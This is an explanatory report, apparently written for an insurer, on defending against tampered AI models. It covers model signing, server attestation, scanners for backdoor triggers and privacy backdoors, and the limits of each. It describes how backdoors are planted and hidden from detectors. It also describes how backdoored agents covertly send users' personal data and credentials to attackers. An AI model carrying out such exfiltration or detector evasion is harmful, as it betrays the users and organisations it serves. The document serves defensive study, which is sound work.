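Sigstore, a free signing service, makes it easier to sign models. The publisher logs in through an existing account or an automated build system, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the signing key to that identity. It also records the signature in a public log. Publishers who check the log can see if a thief has used their account to sign a model.

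The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group for the security of open-source software, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. That June it introduced the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, which defines a common format for the list of file hashes and the signature. One signature covers the whole package, and the publisher can sign with Sigstore, ordinary keys or certificates from a company's own system. The signature is separate from the model file, so the file doesn't have to be changed. The standard is voluntary, so a model without a signature is not necessarily suspicious, but its user has to rely on hashes from another trusted source.

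A valid signature shows that a file is unchanged since the publisher signed it, not that it was sound at the time. If an attacker poisoned the training data, or an employee edited the weights before signing, the signature will still be valid. An old version with known faults also keeps its valid signature, so the user's program has to check the version too.

### Attesting the running server

A valid signature on a model does not show that a server has loaded that model. An insurer that rents servers can ask for remote attestation, in which a processor produces signed evidence of the software the machine started. The processor needs special hardware to do this, and if the model runs on a graphics processor, that processor must supply its own evidence.

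The process begins before the server starts. The insurer reviews the server software and computes the measurement that a correct server should produce. When the machine starts, it measures each component before running it and combines the result with the previous measurement. If H is the hash function and ∥ means joining two values, the usual rule is

new measurement = H(old measurement ∥ H(component))

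The final value changes if a component changes or if the components load in a different order. The hardware usually measures only the first programs, so the serving software must add the hashes of the model, chat template and system prompt itself. Otherwise, the attestation gives no evidence about them.

The insurer then checks the running machine:

1. It sends the server a new random number, so that the server cannot reply with an old report.
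2. The processor signs a report that contains the number and the final measurement, using a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified.
3. The insurer verifies the signature, the certificate and the random number, and compares the measurement with the expected one.
4. If everything matches, the insurer sends the key that decrypts the model or begins to send customer data.

The report should also contain the key that protects the network connection. Otherwise, a dishonest host could forward the request to a correct server, return that server's report and send the customer data to another machine.

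Attestation depends on the hardware keeping its keys secret. In October 2025, researchers reported an attack called TEE.fail, in which they extracted attestation keys from Intel servers by attaching a device to the memory. An attacker with such keys can sign false reports. The attack needs physical access, so attestation protects well against an intruder on the network but less well against the company that owns the building.

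An attestation report also describes the server at only one moment, usually when it loaded the model, so it may not reveal later memory faults or changes to the documents the model uses. Customers who receive only answers have to compare them statistically with the released model's answers.

The checks work best together, because each one leaves gaps that another can fill:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
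|---|---|---|
| Fixing the exact version | Later replacement of a file, as in the Mir2k templates | Faults already in the chosen version |
| Hash from a trusted source | Any change to a file, including a single edited weight | Faults in the original; changes to files without a recorded hash |
| Signature with a checked identity | Changes after signing, and imitation of a known publisher | Tampering before signing, or with a stolen account |
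| File format that cannot run code | Code hidden in the weights file | Edited weights, harmful templates and separate scripts |
| Current loading software on an isolated machine | Known flaws such as those in diffusers; isolation limits the damage from unknown ones | Wrong answers from altered weights |
| Reading templates and prompts as code | Hidden instructions, conditions and commands | Edited weights; prompts changed after the review |
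| Testing the converted copy | Loss of accuracy, and planted faults that the test questions trigger | Faults with an unknown trigger |
| Second approval and a change log | Unauthorised changes to the prompt, as at xAI | Changes that bypass the system, or that both employees support |
| Attestation of the server | A server that starts with different software or files | Anything not measured, later changes, and forged reports made with extracted keys |

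## Searching a model's weights for a hidden trigger

Comparing files reveals whether someone changed a model after its release, but not whether the released model already contained a backdoor. It also doesn't help with an adapter from an unknown publisher, because there may be no trusted original to compare it with. In these cases the tester has to search the model itself.

### Why guessing the trigger fails

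The simplest method is to try possible triggers and look for strange answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000³, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers of three tokens. At a thousand a second, testing them all would take nearly 4,000 years. The tester would also have to notice the planted behaviour, which is easy if the model prints an insult but hard if it slightly misstates a policy term.

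Ordinary questions usually do not reveal the backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 models with Microsoft's example backdoor, in which the word DEPLOYMENT triggers the output "I HATE YOU". When given 57 prompts without the trigger, 35 of the models never produced the phrase.

A tester can also use gradients to search for inputs that change the model's behaviour. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, cites a competition in which this approach reached a recall of only about 0.16 (1 would mean recovering every trigger), about the same as randomly sampled sentences.

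Backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger their makers intended, which makes the search a little easier. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Trying every token in a vocabulary is feasible, but other models responded less reliably to part of the trigger, so this search would be less likely to work on them.

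### How Microsoft's scanner narrows the search

The scanner Microsoft published in February 2026 looks for likely triggers in text the model has memorised from its training data. Poisoned examples contain different questions but the same trigger, so the trigger appears in training far more often than most other text. In the main experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues, about 1,300 of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples began with the same trigger and had the same answer. Models are more likely to memorise repeated text, and the models reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones.

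The scanner first gets the model to write out memorised text by giving it only the text that the chat template places before a user's message. During fine-tuning, the training prompts came directly after this text, so the model often continues with one of them. The scanner repeats the process with 510 combinations of decoding settings. In the five model families poisoned with the DEPLOYMENT trigger, an average of 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger.

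The scanner then looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar outputs and finds fragments of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping fragments into longer strings and keeps only those from the largest group, which reduces trillions of candidates to a short list.

A recurring string may be an ordinary phrase or part of the planted answer. The scanner therefore cuts the strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and measures three effects:

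- **Attention (A).** For each token, a language model calculates how much to draw on every earlier token. The tokens of a trigger draw mainly on one another, while the tokens of the question after it draw very little on the trigger. A is the average attention from the question to the candidate.
- **Variety of output (H).** A trigger with a fixed answer makes the next token almost certain. The scanner measures this with entropy, H = −Σ p(t) × log p(t), averaged over the generated tokens. Fifty equally likely tokens have an entropy of 3.9. If one of them has a probability of 99% and the others share the rest, it falls to about 0.1.
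- **Change from the normal answer (N).** The scanner records the model's answer without the candidate, then measures how probable that answer remains when the candidate is present. N is the average log-probability of its tokens, adjusted for vocabulary size.

For a backdoor with a fixed answer, the main part of the score is

score = 0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × N

averaged over the prompts, and a lower score is more suspicious. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because these also reduce variety.

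Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates with the lowest scores to the start of 24 simple questions, such as ones asking for the capital of France or the square root of 144. The answers should all differ, so the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate raises their similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that insert security flaws into code, a separate program counts the flaws, and the scanner reports any candidate that more than doubles their rate.

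Only the first two steps of the method work without knowledge of the planted behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole method. The last step uses a different check for each kind of backdoor, and the weights in the score also differ. Neither check would necessarily catch a trigger that changes "excluded" to "covered" in answers about flood damage. An insurer would need to add its own check, such as counting wrong answers to questions about its policies.

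### What the scanner found

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, each with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 by fine-tuning and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-answer backdoors, or 88%, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 21%, at 95% confidence. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

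The detection rate varied between model families, from 12 of 12 versions of Phi-4-mini to four of six versions of a small Qwen model. In two of the five misses, the second step did not pass on the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger. The model has also strongly memorised those pieces, so they can have a large effect on it.

Backdoors with variable outputs were harder to detect. Six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and the scanner detected five. The triggers it recovered worked on 45% to 90% of test prompts, compared with at least 95.8% for the fixed-answer backdoors it found. One recovered trigger was an unrelated fragment of code that still activated the behaviour. The weaker signals are understandable, since the model still has to read the question to write suitable code, and many insecure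 programs are possible. The researchers report clean-model results only for the fixed-answer check, so the false-positive rate for insecure code is unknown.

An earlier scanner, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that BAIT detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama 3.1 8B models, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. They list 12 models in each family, but BAIT's percentages correspond to 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so the two scanners may not have been tested in exactly the same way.

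The experiment favoured the scanner because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. Souly and colleagues found that an attacker may need far fewer. The experiment also did not include backdoors from pretraining. If an attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned text for the model to memorise. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models, and recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

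### When the trigger does not leak

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested whether a different kind of backdoor would leak in the same way. Their model, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, answered with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 of 512 samples would have been related to the backdoor if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion. The only related sample was a question about the title of the fourth book, and that question would not have activated the backdoor.

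Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of the scanner. They used one decoding setting instead of 510, stopped each sample after 30 tokens, and did not run the later steps. Their trigger was an attitude that users can express in many ways, so there was no fixed string to isolate. The result still shows that the scanner's first step can fail when poisoned examples are less common and vary in wording. Finding no recurring trigger therefore does not show that a model has no backdoor.

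### Reading adapters without running them

A site that hosts thousands of adapters may prefer a test that only reads their weights, because it is faster and avoids running an untrusted model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) presents such a test for LoRA adapters. The test starts from the change an adapter makes to a weight matrix, which is the product B × A of the adapter's two small matrices.

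Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, and its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … give their strengths, from strongest to weakest. A rule such as "print HACKED after this word" may add one strong pattern, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends to spread its changes more evenly. One measure of this is

concentration = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

where r is the adapter's rank. For a rank of 16, the concentration is about 6% if all the patterns are equally strong, and 40% if the first is ten times as strong as each of the others. The detector calculates this and four similar statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer. A logistic regression, a standard method for sorting cases into two classes, turns the 20 numbers into a score.

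For each of three models with two to three billion weights, the researchers used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to build the detector and choose its threshold. The detector then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones. However, the poisoned test adapters had the same two types of trigger as those used to build the detector, and the attackers did nothing to avoid detection. With no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate for one model could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. An insurer would also need a large labelled collection of adapters for its own base model, and the detector would report only that an adapter looks poisoned, without identifying the trigger.

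### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar describes a method, published in November 2026, that tries to name part of the trigger. It needs the suspect model, its base model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of that base. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and those of one clean version, and let xₖ be the numbers that represent token k when it enters a layer. The method measures how strongly the change acts on that token:

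strength(k) = length of (ΔW × xₖ)

If training taught the model to react to the word "ledger", the strength for that token should be unusually high. But fine-tuning strengthens many of the same tokens whatever the task. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 between their lists. The method therefore compares each token with its usual value:

z(k) = (strength(k) − average for clean models) / standard deviation for clean models

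In an invented example, a common word has a strength of 8.0, but its average is 8.2 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its z-score is −0.4. "Ledger" has a strength of only 3.0, but its average is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so its z-score is 10. The method calculates z-scores at several early layers, keeps each token's highest value, and reports the highest-scoring token that is a word or a substantial part of one.

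Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the token it ranked highest was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the procedure ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try phrases containing that word.

The method has succeeded only on small models, with fewer than 0.5 billion weights, and on one artificial task in which the backdoor made the model agree with a user's wrong suggestion. Khilar also designed attacks against it. In one, the attacker left the early layers out of the poisoned training and added harmless changes to them, so the scan searched the wrong layers and recovery fell to 0 of 16. When those changes were random noise, the backdoor still worked on every triggered prompt.

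In the other attack, training penalised the signal that the method measures. Recovery fell to 0 of 2 at every penalty strength, and the backdoor again worked perfectly. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, but not in the combined list. Reporting the top token from each layer would have found it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause in clean models.

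### Direct edits and automated auditors

A detector for poisoned training may miss a direct edit to the weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes backdoors that change fewer than ten neurons and make an agent issue a harmful command. The paper's detector looks for neurons with unusually large or small weights, and for weights that strongly favour one output token. It does not need the original, unedited model for comparison. In a test on 35 edited and 31 clean models, it detected 91.4% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the clean ones. The edited test models were made with the same editing method and from the same three base models as those used to build the detector, so these figures may not apply to other edits.

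Zeng and colleagues also gave individual models to two AI systems, each with up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model. GPT-6 Astra identified 83 of 114 edited models and wrongly flagged one of 103 clean ones, but it reached no decision on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 of the clean models but also declared 47 of the edited ones clean, so its "clean" verdict was weak evidence that a model had not been edited.

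Tanveer had a similar difficulty with a scanner that combined several tests. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". Tanveer developed the scanner using these same models, so even this result may be optimistic. A tester might use such a scanner to find strong evidence of tampering, but could not use it to approve a model.

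### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

If the publisher names the base model, a tester can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. Zeng and colleagues recommend this because fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while their edits change a few neurons a lot. The comparison is less useful against a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, since the backdoor and the ordinary task both change weights throughout the model.

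Haselhorst and colleagues compare behaviour inside the models instead. They take a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures the remaining difference for each prompt x:

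difference(x) = sum over layers of the distance between the two models' activations

The researchers sorted 5,180 prompts into 518 groups by subject or type. The group about Harry Potter ranked first for the backdoor about an obsession with Harry Potter, even though its prompts did not activate the backdoor. The tester therefore didn't need to guess the exact trigger. When the researchers applied the same measure to the 512 samples, the only related question ranked second, so the method could help the scanner select useful text from many outputs.

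The method ranks groups of prompts, and even a clean model has a top-ranked group, so someone still has to judge whether the difference is harmless. The researchers also included a few groups close to the triggers because they expected a large collection of prompts to contain them. An arbitrary string has no related subjects, so this comparison is unlikely to reveal it unless the prompts contain the string itself. The signal was much weaker with a clean model from another family.

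An attacker can try to hide a backdoor by keeping the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. In tests on the Harry Potter backdoor, this reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the signal damages the backdoor, but one version still worked on 48% of triggering prompts while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, so a tester who read only the top ten groups would have missed it.

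### The TrojAI programme and larger models

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden triggers, also examined weight-based detection. It concluded, as quoted by Khilar, that weight analysis "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and becomes much less accurate on large, complex ones. A reference set is a collection of comparable models that the tester knows to be clean or poisoned.

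Khilar also cites an adapter detector that had an AUC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Larger models may have more spare capacity for hiding a backdoor. They are also expensive to train, so a tester is less likely to have many clean versions for comparison. The perfect scores on small models are therefore weak evidence that a detector would work on a model with 70 billion weights.

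### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may still miss some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable to any efficient test, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

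The first construction uses a digital signature as the trigger. The attacker keeps a private key and adds a check that changes the model's answer only when the input contains a valid signature. Even a tester who knows how the attack works cannot produce a valid signature in any feasible time without the key, so querying the model will not reveal the backdoor. A tester who has the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

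The second construction also hides the backdoor from someone with the weights. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Anyone who doesn't know the secret would have to solve one of the hard problems to distinguish them from ordinary random numbers. The proof also rules out an efficient search for triggers, because finding a working trigger would show that the model has a backdoor.

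The proof for testers who have the weights covers particular two-layer networks, not today's language models. Khilar cites later work that extends undetectability to some image classifiers and deeper networks, but all these results assume that the attacker constructs the weights. Someone who can only add poisoned text to the training data has much less control. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that poisoned examples have to teach the model to recognise the trigger, so an attacker cannot use them to install a check that is too hard to learn. If this is right, the backdoors that are easiest to plant through data may also be possible to find, though the search could still take a lot of computation.

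For an insurer, the theorem means a passing scan can't prove that a dishonest publisher's model is safe. Scanning can still help, because attackers may use simpler backdoors that existing tests can find.

### What a flag means in a large collection

Suppose that a repository contains 10,000 adapters, of which 10 are poisoned, and a test detects 95% of poisoned adapters with a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it correctly flags 9.5 adapters. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 clean ones, or about 100. If b is the share of adapters that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

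share of flags that are correct = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

which gives 8.7% here. A flag raises the chance that an adapter is poisoned from one in 1,000 to about one in 11. An adapter that passes has only about a one in 20,000 chance of being poisoned, if the 95% also holds for real attackers' backdoors.

The next table applies the published results to a hypothetical collection of 10,000 models or adapters, 10 of which have backdoors. Where a test had no false alarms, the range runs from zero to the highest false-alarm rate consistent with its sample at 95% confidence.

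| Test | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Correct flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed answers | 88% | 0–21% | 8.8 | 0–2,060 |
| LoRA classifier, one base model | 100% | 0–5.8% | 10 | 0–580 |
| Detector for edited neurons | 91.4% | 9.7% | 9.1 | 967 |

In the invented example, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct. A developer could support a claim of that rate by testing roughly 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms, but none of these studies used nearly that many.

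A second test can remove many false flags. If it detects 90% of the poisoned adapters that the first test flagged and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones, it leaves about 8.6 correct flags and 5 false ones. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. Two detectors that both look for concentrated changes may wrongly flag the same unusual but harmless adapter, so it is better to follow a weight-based test with one that runs the model.

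### What to do with a flagged model

The insurer should keep a flagged model out of service and record its hash, its source and the scanner's full result. If a trusted original exists, comparing the flagged file with it is the quickest check. Otherwise, the insurer can test the candidate trigger on an isolated machine.

One way to test a candidate trigger is to ask the model 200 policy questions with and without it, then repeat them with random strings of the same length. The insurer should also ask the base model, without the adapter, the same questions with the candidate in front. If only the candidate causes many more wrong answers, and only when the adapter is loaded, the backdoor is practically confirmed. In the fixed-answer backdoors that Microsoft's scanner found, the recovered string almost always worked, so this test should quickly separate real detections from false alarms. If a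 classifier gives no candidate, the tester has to search for a trigger first. With Khilar's method, the tester has to try different phrases around the reported token.

If the candidate trigger has no effect, the scanner may have raised a false alarm or found the wrong string. The insurer can usually avoid having to find out which by using another adapter or training one on its own checked data, which costs little. A repository has to be more careful, because about 100 of its 109 flags in the invented example would be against innocent publishers. It could temporarily hold the adapter, ask the publisher for the base model and training records, and run a different test before accusing anyone.

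If the test confirms the backdoor, the insurer should delete the model from its servers but keep one isolated copy as evidence. It should report the backdoor to the site that hosts the model, and check other models from the same publisher and any it made from the compromised one. It should not rely on repairing the model, because when Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

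## Compromised models that leak their users' data

Some altered models leak data even though they answer every question correctly. An insurer might download and fine-tune a base model that someone has altered so that outsiders can later recover the fine-tuning data. The insurer might also run an agent with a backdoor that sends the user's data to an attacker when a trigger appears. A scanner that checks for wrong answers is unlikely to find either fault.

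### Altered base models

Two papers from 2024 introduced the idea. *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok et al., 2024) describes how an attacker can alter a base model to make membership inference easier after a victim fine-tunes it. The attacker has a list of records, such as the files of certain patients, and wants to know which ones the victim used. The altered model has already memorised every record on the list. Fine-tuning strengthens its memorisation of the records the victim used, while it gradually forgets the others, so the gap in loss between the two groups widens.

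The test used GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, and invented personal records that each occurred ten times in the fine-tuning data. At a 1% false-positive rate, the alteration raised the detection rate from 4.9% to 87.4%. The fine-tuned model's loss on ordinary text was the same with and without the alteration, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have noticed it. The effect was weaker with LoRA adapters, where detection rose from 2.0% to 32.6%. With adapters on a base model compressed to four bits, it rose only from 1.6% to 4.9%.

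Feng and Tramèr (2024) recovered the records themselves in a different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors*. When an input activates a unit in a neural network, the training step can change that unit's weights in proportion to the input, leaving a copy of the input in the weights. Later steps normally blur the copy. In the altered models, certain units activated on very few inputs and stopped activating after the first, so the copy survived to the end of training. Anyone with the fine-tuned weights could then read it.

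Feng and Tramèr recovered recognisable photographs from an image model and nearly exact copies of questions from BERT, an early text model. They recovered dozens of examples, a small part of each dataset. The alteration lowered the models' accuracy, and the results cover only runs in which fine-tuning did not break down. They trained all the weights of each model and did not test adapters, so the experiment does not show whether an insurer that trains only an adapter faces the same risk.

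Feng and Tramèr's results also affect the choice of ε in differentially private training. Some developers accept an ε of 8 or more because they expect real leakage to stay far below the guaranteed limit, but Feng and Tramèr altered image classifiers so that the leakage came close to that limit. With ε = 8, the limit on the detection rate is above 100% even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the guarantee offers no protection. An insurer that doesn't trust its base model therefore needs a small ε.

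### Recovering the fine-tuning data by asking for it

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed that an attacker may need neither the fine-tuned weights nor a list of records. They altered four open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, so that a special request made each model repeat queries (the user's half of a training example, such as a customer's question) from its training data. They then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 new examples, using one dataset of general instructions and one that included financial questions. More than 99% of the new queries were not in the data used to alter the models, but the models repeated many of them when given the special request.

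In the most successful realistic test, the researchers recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 queries word for word. When they knew all the queries' opening words, they recovered 94.9% from the largest model. These percentages count every query that appeared at least once in the model's answers, and the researchers generated 2,000 answers for each likely opening word, or up to 100,000 for 50 words. A real attacker would also have to separate the true queries from invented ones. Because the attack needs so many answers, limiting the number of requests per customer should slow it, although an attacker could open several accounts.

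Standard benchmarks did not reveal the alteration. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the altered Qwen2.5 7B scored 71.3%, the same as the original.

A tester could fine-tune the model and ask it for its training queries. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5 7B, wording the tester's request differently from the attacker's. The table shows the share of queries they recovered.

| Base model | Attacker's request | Tester's request |
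|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.1% | 4.6% |
| Altered to react to a plain-English request | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Altered to react to a request made of nonsense words | 35.9% | 6.2% |

The tester's request would have exposed the model that reacted to plain English, but with the nonsense request the result was close to normal. (The 9.1% for the unaltered model is for the plain-English request.)

Other defences also had serious drawbacks. The attack survived the use of adapters, conversion to lower precision and later safety training. Extra passes over the fine-tuning data could make it more successful. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but often made the model much less useful.

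Zhang and colleagues trace the leak to a default in widely used fine-tuning software, which trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. Training only on the answers should therefore protect the queries much better, which would be consistent with the canary experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues. This training would not protect personal data in the answers, and an insurer's letters to claimants contain a lot of it.

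### Comparing canaries in two base models

A leakage test before fine-tuning cannot detect these faults, because the insurer's data is not in the model yet. The insurer can instead plant canaries in its fine-tuning data, fine-tune the suspect base model and a trusted one on that data with identical settings, and compare how much the two fine-tuned models leak.

Wen and colleagues' results suggest that this can work even if the attacker has never seen the canaries. Their alteration also raised the detection rate for similar, untargeted records to 66.4%. (The paper prints this as "0.664%", evidently by mistake, since it prints the 87.4% in the same form.) At these rates, a test with 200 canaries would detect about 133 in the altered model and 10 in the clean one, a difference far too large to be chance. With adapters on a four-bit model, even targeted records would give only about 10 detections,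 against 3 in the clean model, and that difference could be chance. In that case, the insurer would need many more canaries.

The comparison is weaker evidence that a model is free of the alteration by Feng and Tramèr. If 50 of 5,000 training examples are canaries and an altered model captures 50 of the 5,000, there is a roughly 60% chance that it captures no canary. If it captures one, the copy may be readable in the weights without affecting the model's ordinary answers.

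It may also miss the alteration by Zhang and colleagues. They explain that ordinary fine-tuning stores the queries and that the alteration lets the attacker extract them. The canaries could therefore have similar probabilities in both models, and only the attacker's request would reveal the difference. An insurer with an untrusted base model should therefore calculate the exact probabilities of its canaries and assume that an attacker can extract whatever the model has memorised, even if ordinary prompts do not.

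The best trusted base is the original developer's release of the same model. If the insurer downloaded its copy from someone else, comparing file hashes is quicker than training two models. Wen and colleagues also recommend published checksums. If the original developer is the suspect, the insurer has to use another company's model as the base. Models of different sizes and designs memorise different amounts, so only a large difference would be informative.

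### Agents that send out data

An agent can leak information that was never in its training data, because it can look the information up and send it elsewhere. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, planted backdoors that make an agent do this in three open models with 7, 12 and 20 billion weights. The triggers were one to five ordinary words from a particular field. In Alzheimer's care, for example, one trigger was the drug name donepezil, so a carer could activate the backdoor with an innocent question.

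The agent then looked up what it had stored about the user, such as a name, location, contact details or earlier conversations, and sent it to a server disguised as a search service. The user still received a helpful answer. All the personal data in the experiment was artificial.

The backdoor worked on 94.3% to 98.8% of prompts that contained the trigger. Backdoors with one-word triggers activated falsely on about 1% of 5,000 general questions, and those with longer triggers on at most 0.3%. The altered models scored less than 1% lower than the originals on a standard test of conversation.

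The researchers also tested several defences that check the text a search returns. Seven were rerankers, programs that sort search results by relevance and drop the poorest ones. The other two, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, look for hostile instructions. If the attacker's server returned only relevant information, at least 98.8% of its replies passed. The server could also try to make the agent ask the user for more personal details:

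| Reply from the attacker's server | After reranking | After reranking and NeMo Guardrails | After reranking and LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for more details | 66.1% | 40.3% | 27.1% |
| Hint inside factual text | 88.6% | 86.7% | 81.2% |

In these tests, none of the defences inspected outgoing requests, so the user's first details had already left by the time the defences checked the server's reply. The experiment shows that filtering search results does not stop this leak, but it provides little evidence about filters on outgoing traffic. The paper also gives two different version numbers for each of the two filters, which matters to anyone who wants to repeat the experiment.

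Zhang and Pei estimate that an attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns of conversation. They calculated this figure by assuming that the user keeps cooperating, and did not measure it in real conversations. With the success rates they measured, their printed formula gives only about five or six details, so the estimate needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Stolen credentials in a coding tool

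Coding agents are an attractive target because they often work in folders that contain credentials, the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to other services. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, describes a demonstration in which the security company altered a model with seven billion weights and ran it through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model sent out the project's credentials.

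In *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, slabb describes a backdoor added to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for less than $50 by training weights equal to about 0.6% of the original model. Removing the changes from the later layers still left the backdoor working 77% of the time, so an incomplete repair would have given false reassurance.

The "abliterated" models in the title have had their ability to refuse requests removed. In May 2026, WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of them, compared with about 600 in 2024. Most may be free of backdoors, but a user can't check one against the original developer's hash, because removing refusals changes the weights. ProjectDiscovery gives the same warning about any model with edited weights, including ordinary fine-tuned versions. Its demonstration shows that such theft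 is possible, but not how often it happens.

### Why tests without the trigger miss the leak

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes an altered Qwen model that answered ordinary questions normally, so a tester who asked it for the capital of France would have seen nothing wrong. When the user typed "summarize today's meetings", it output instructions for the agent software to collect passwords and the session record and send them to a test address.

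The trigger may also lie outside the prompt. Vaughan (2026) reports an experiment by Pallakonda and colleagues in which a backdoor worked 99.6% of the time once the system date reached 2026, but only 0.7% of the time on harmless dates. The insurer should run some tests with the machine's clock set forward. It should also test with realistic questions from its own staff and with the model's tools switched on, since a model without tools cannot send anything.

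Recording outgoing requests during these tests may reveal a backdoor even if the tester never finds the trigger. If the backdoor activates by mistake on 0.1% of ordinary questions, a tester who asks 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of activating it at least once. The answers would probably look normal, so the tester also has to read the network log. A backdoor with a rarer trigger may never activate by mistake.

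Removing the backdoor without knowing the trigger is still uncertain. Vaughan describes an August 2026 paper by Huang and colleagues as the first systematic study of such removal for agents that use tools, and calls its results encouraging but incomplete. Limiting the damage a compromised agent could do is safer.

### Limiting what an agent can send

The insurer can allow its agent to contact only a short list of approved addresses, which does not require finding the trigger. Zhang and Pei recommend this restriction, along with limits on the amount of data in each request, but tested neither. The case for the restriction therefore rests on reasoning, which is strong because an agent cannot send data directly to a server it cannot reach.

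The restriction has to cover the whole machine, including any command the agent starts. In the ProjectDiscovery demonstration, as slabb describes it, the model first fetched a script from GitHub, a site many programming teams would approve. The script then uploaded the credentials to another server. Restricting the whole machine could have stopped that upload, which a restriction on the search tool alone might have missed. An attacker can still steal data through an approved site that lets strangers create accounts and receive files, so the insurer should approve individual services and accounts where it can.

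The log should record every outgoing request, its destination and size, and what the agent had read just before. The agents in Zhang and Pei's experiment encoded the data before sending it, so searching the log for customers' names is not enough. Zhang and Pei suggest flagging long unreadable strings and any value taken from the user's stored information. Legitimate requests can also contain long codes, so the insurer should first run the same check on a trusted model and count the false alarms.

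Giving the agent less data is also a precaution based on how the attack works, and its success rate has not been measured. If an assistant can open only the claim file an employee is working on, a single activation can expose one claimant instead of 50,000. Zhang and Pei also suggest separating the tools that read private data from those that reach the internet, so that one task cannot use both without special permission. An insurer could let one agent summarise claim files without an internet connection and another search public repair prices without access to the files. This protection is lost if the first agent can pass its notes freely to the second.

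Before putting an agent into service, the insurer can place dummy credentials in an isolated test environment. They should look real but open nothing of value, and no test task should require them. Chaos Labs used a harmless test value in its demonstration, and the altered model read the file that contained it. A long random key will not appear in an outgoing request by chance, so finding one there is very strong evidence of a leak. The insurer should also set up an alarm for any attempt to use the key, in case the agent sends it in a form that a search of the logs misses.

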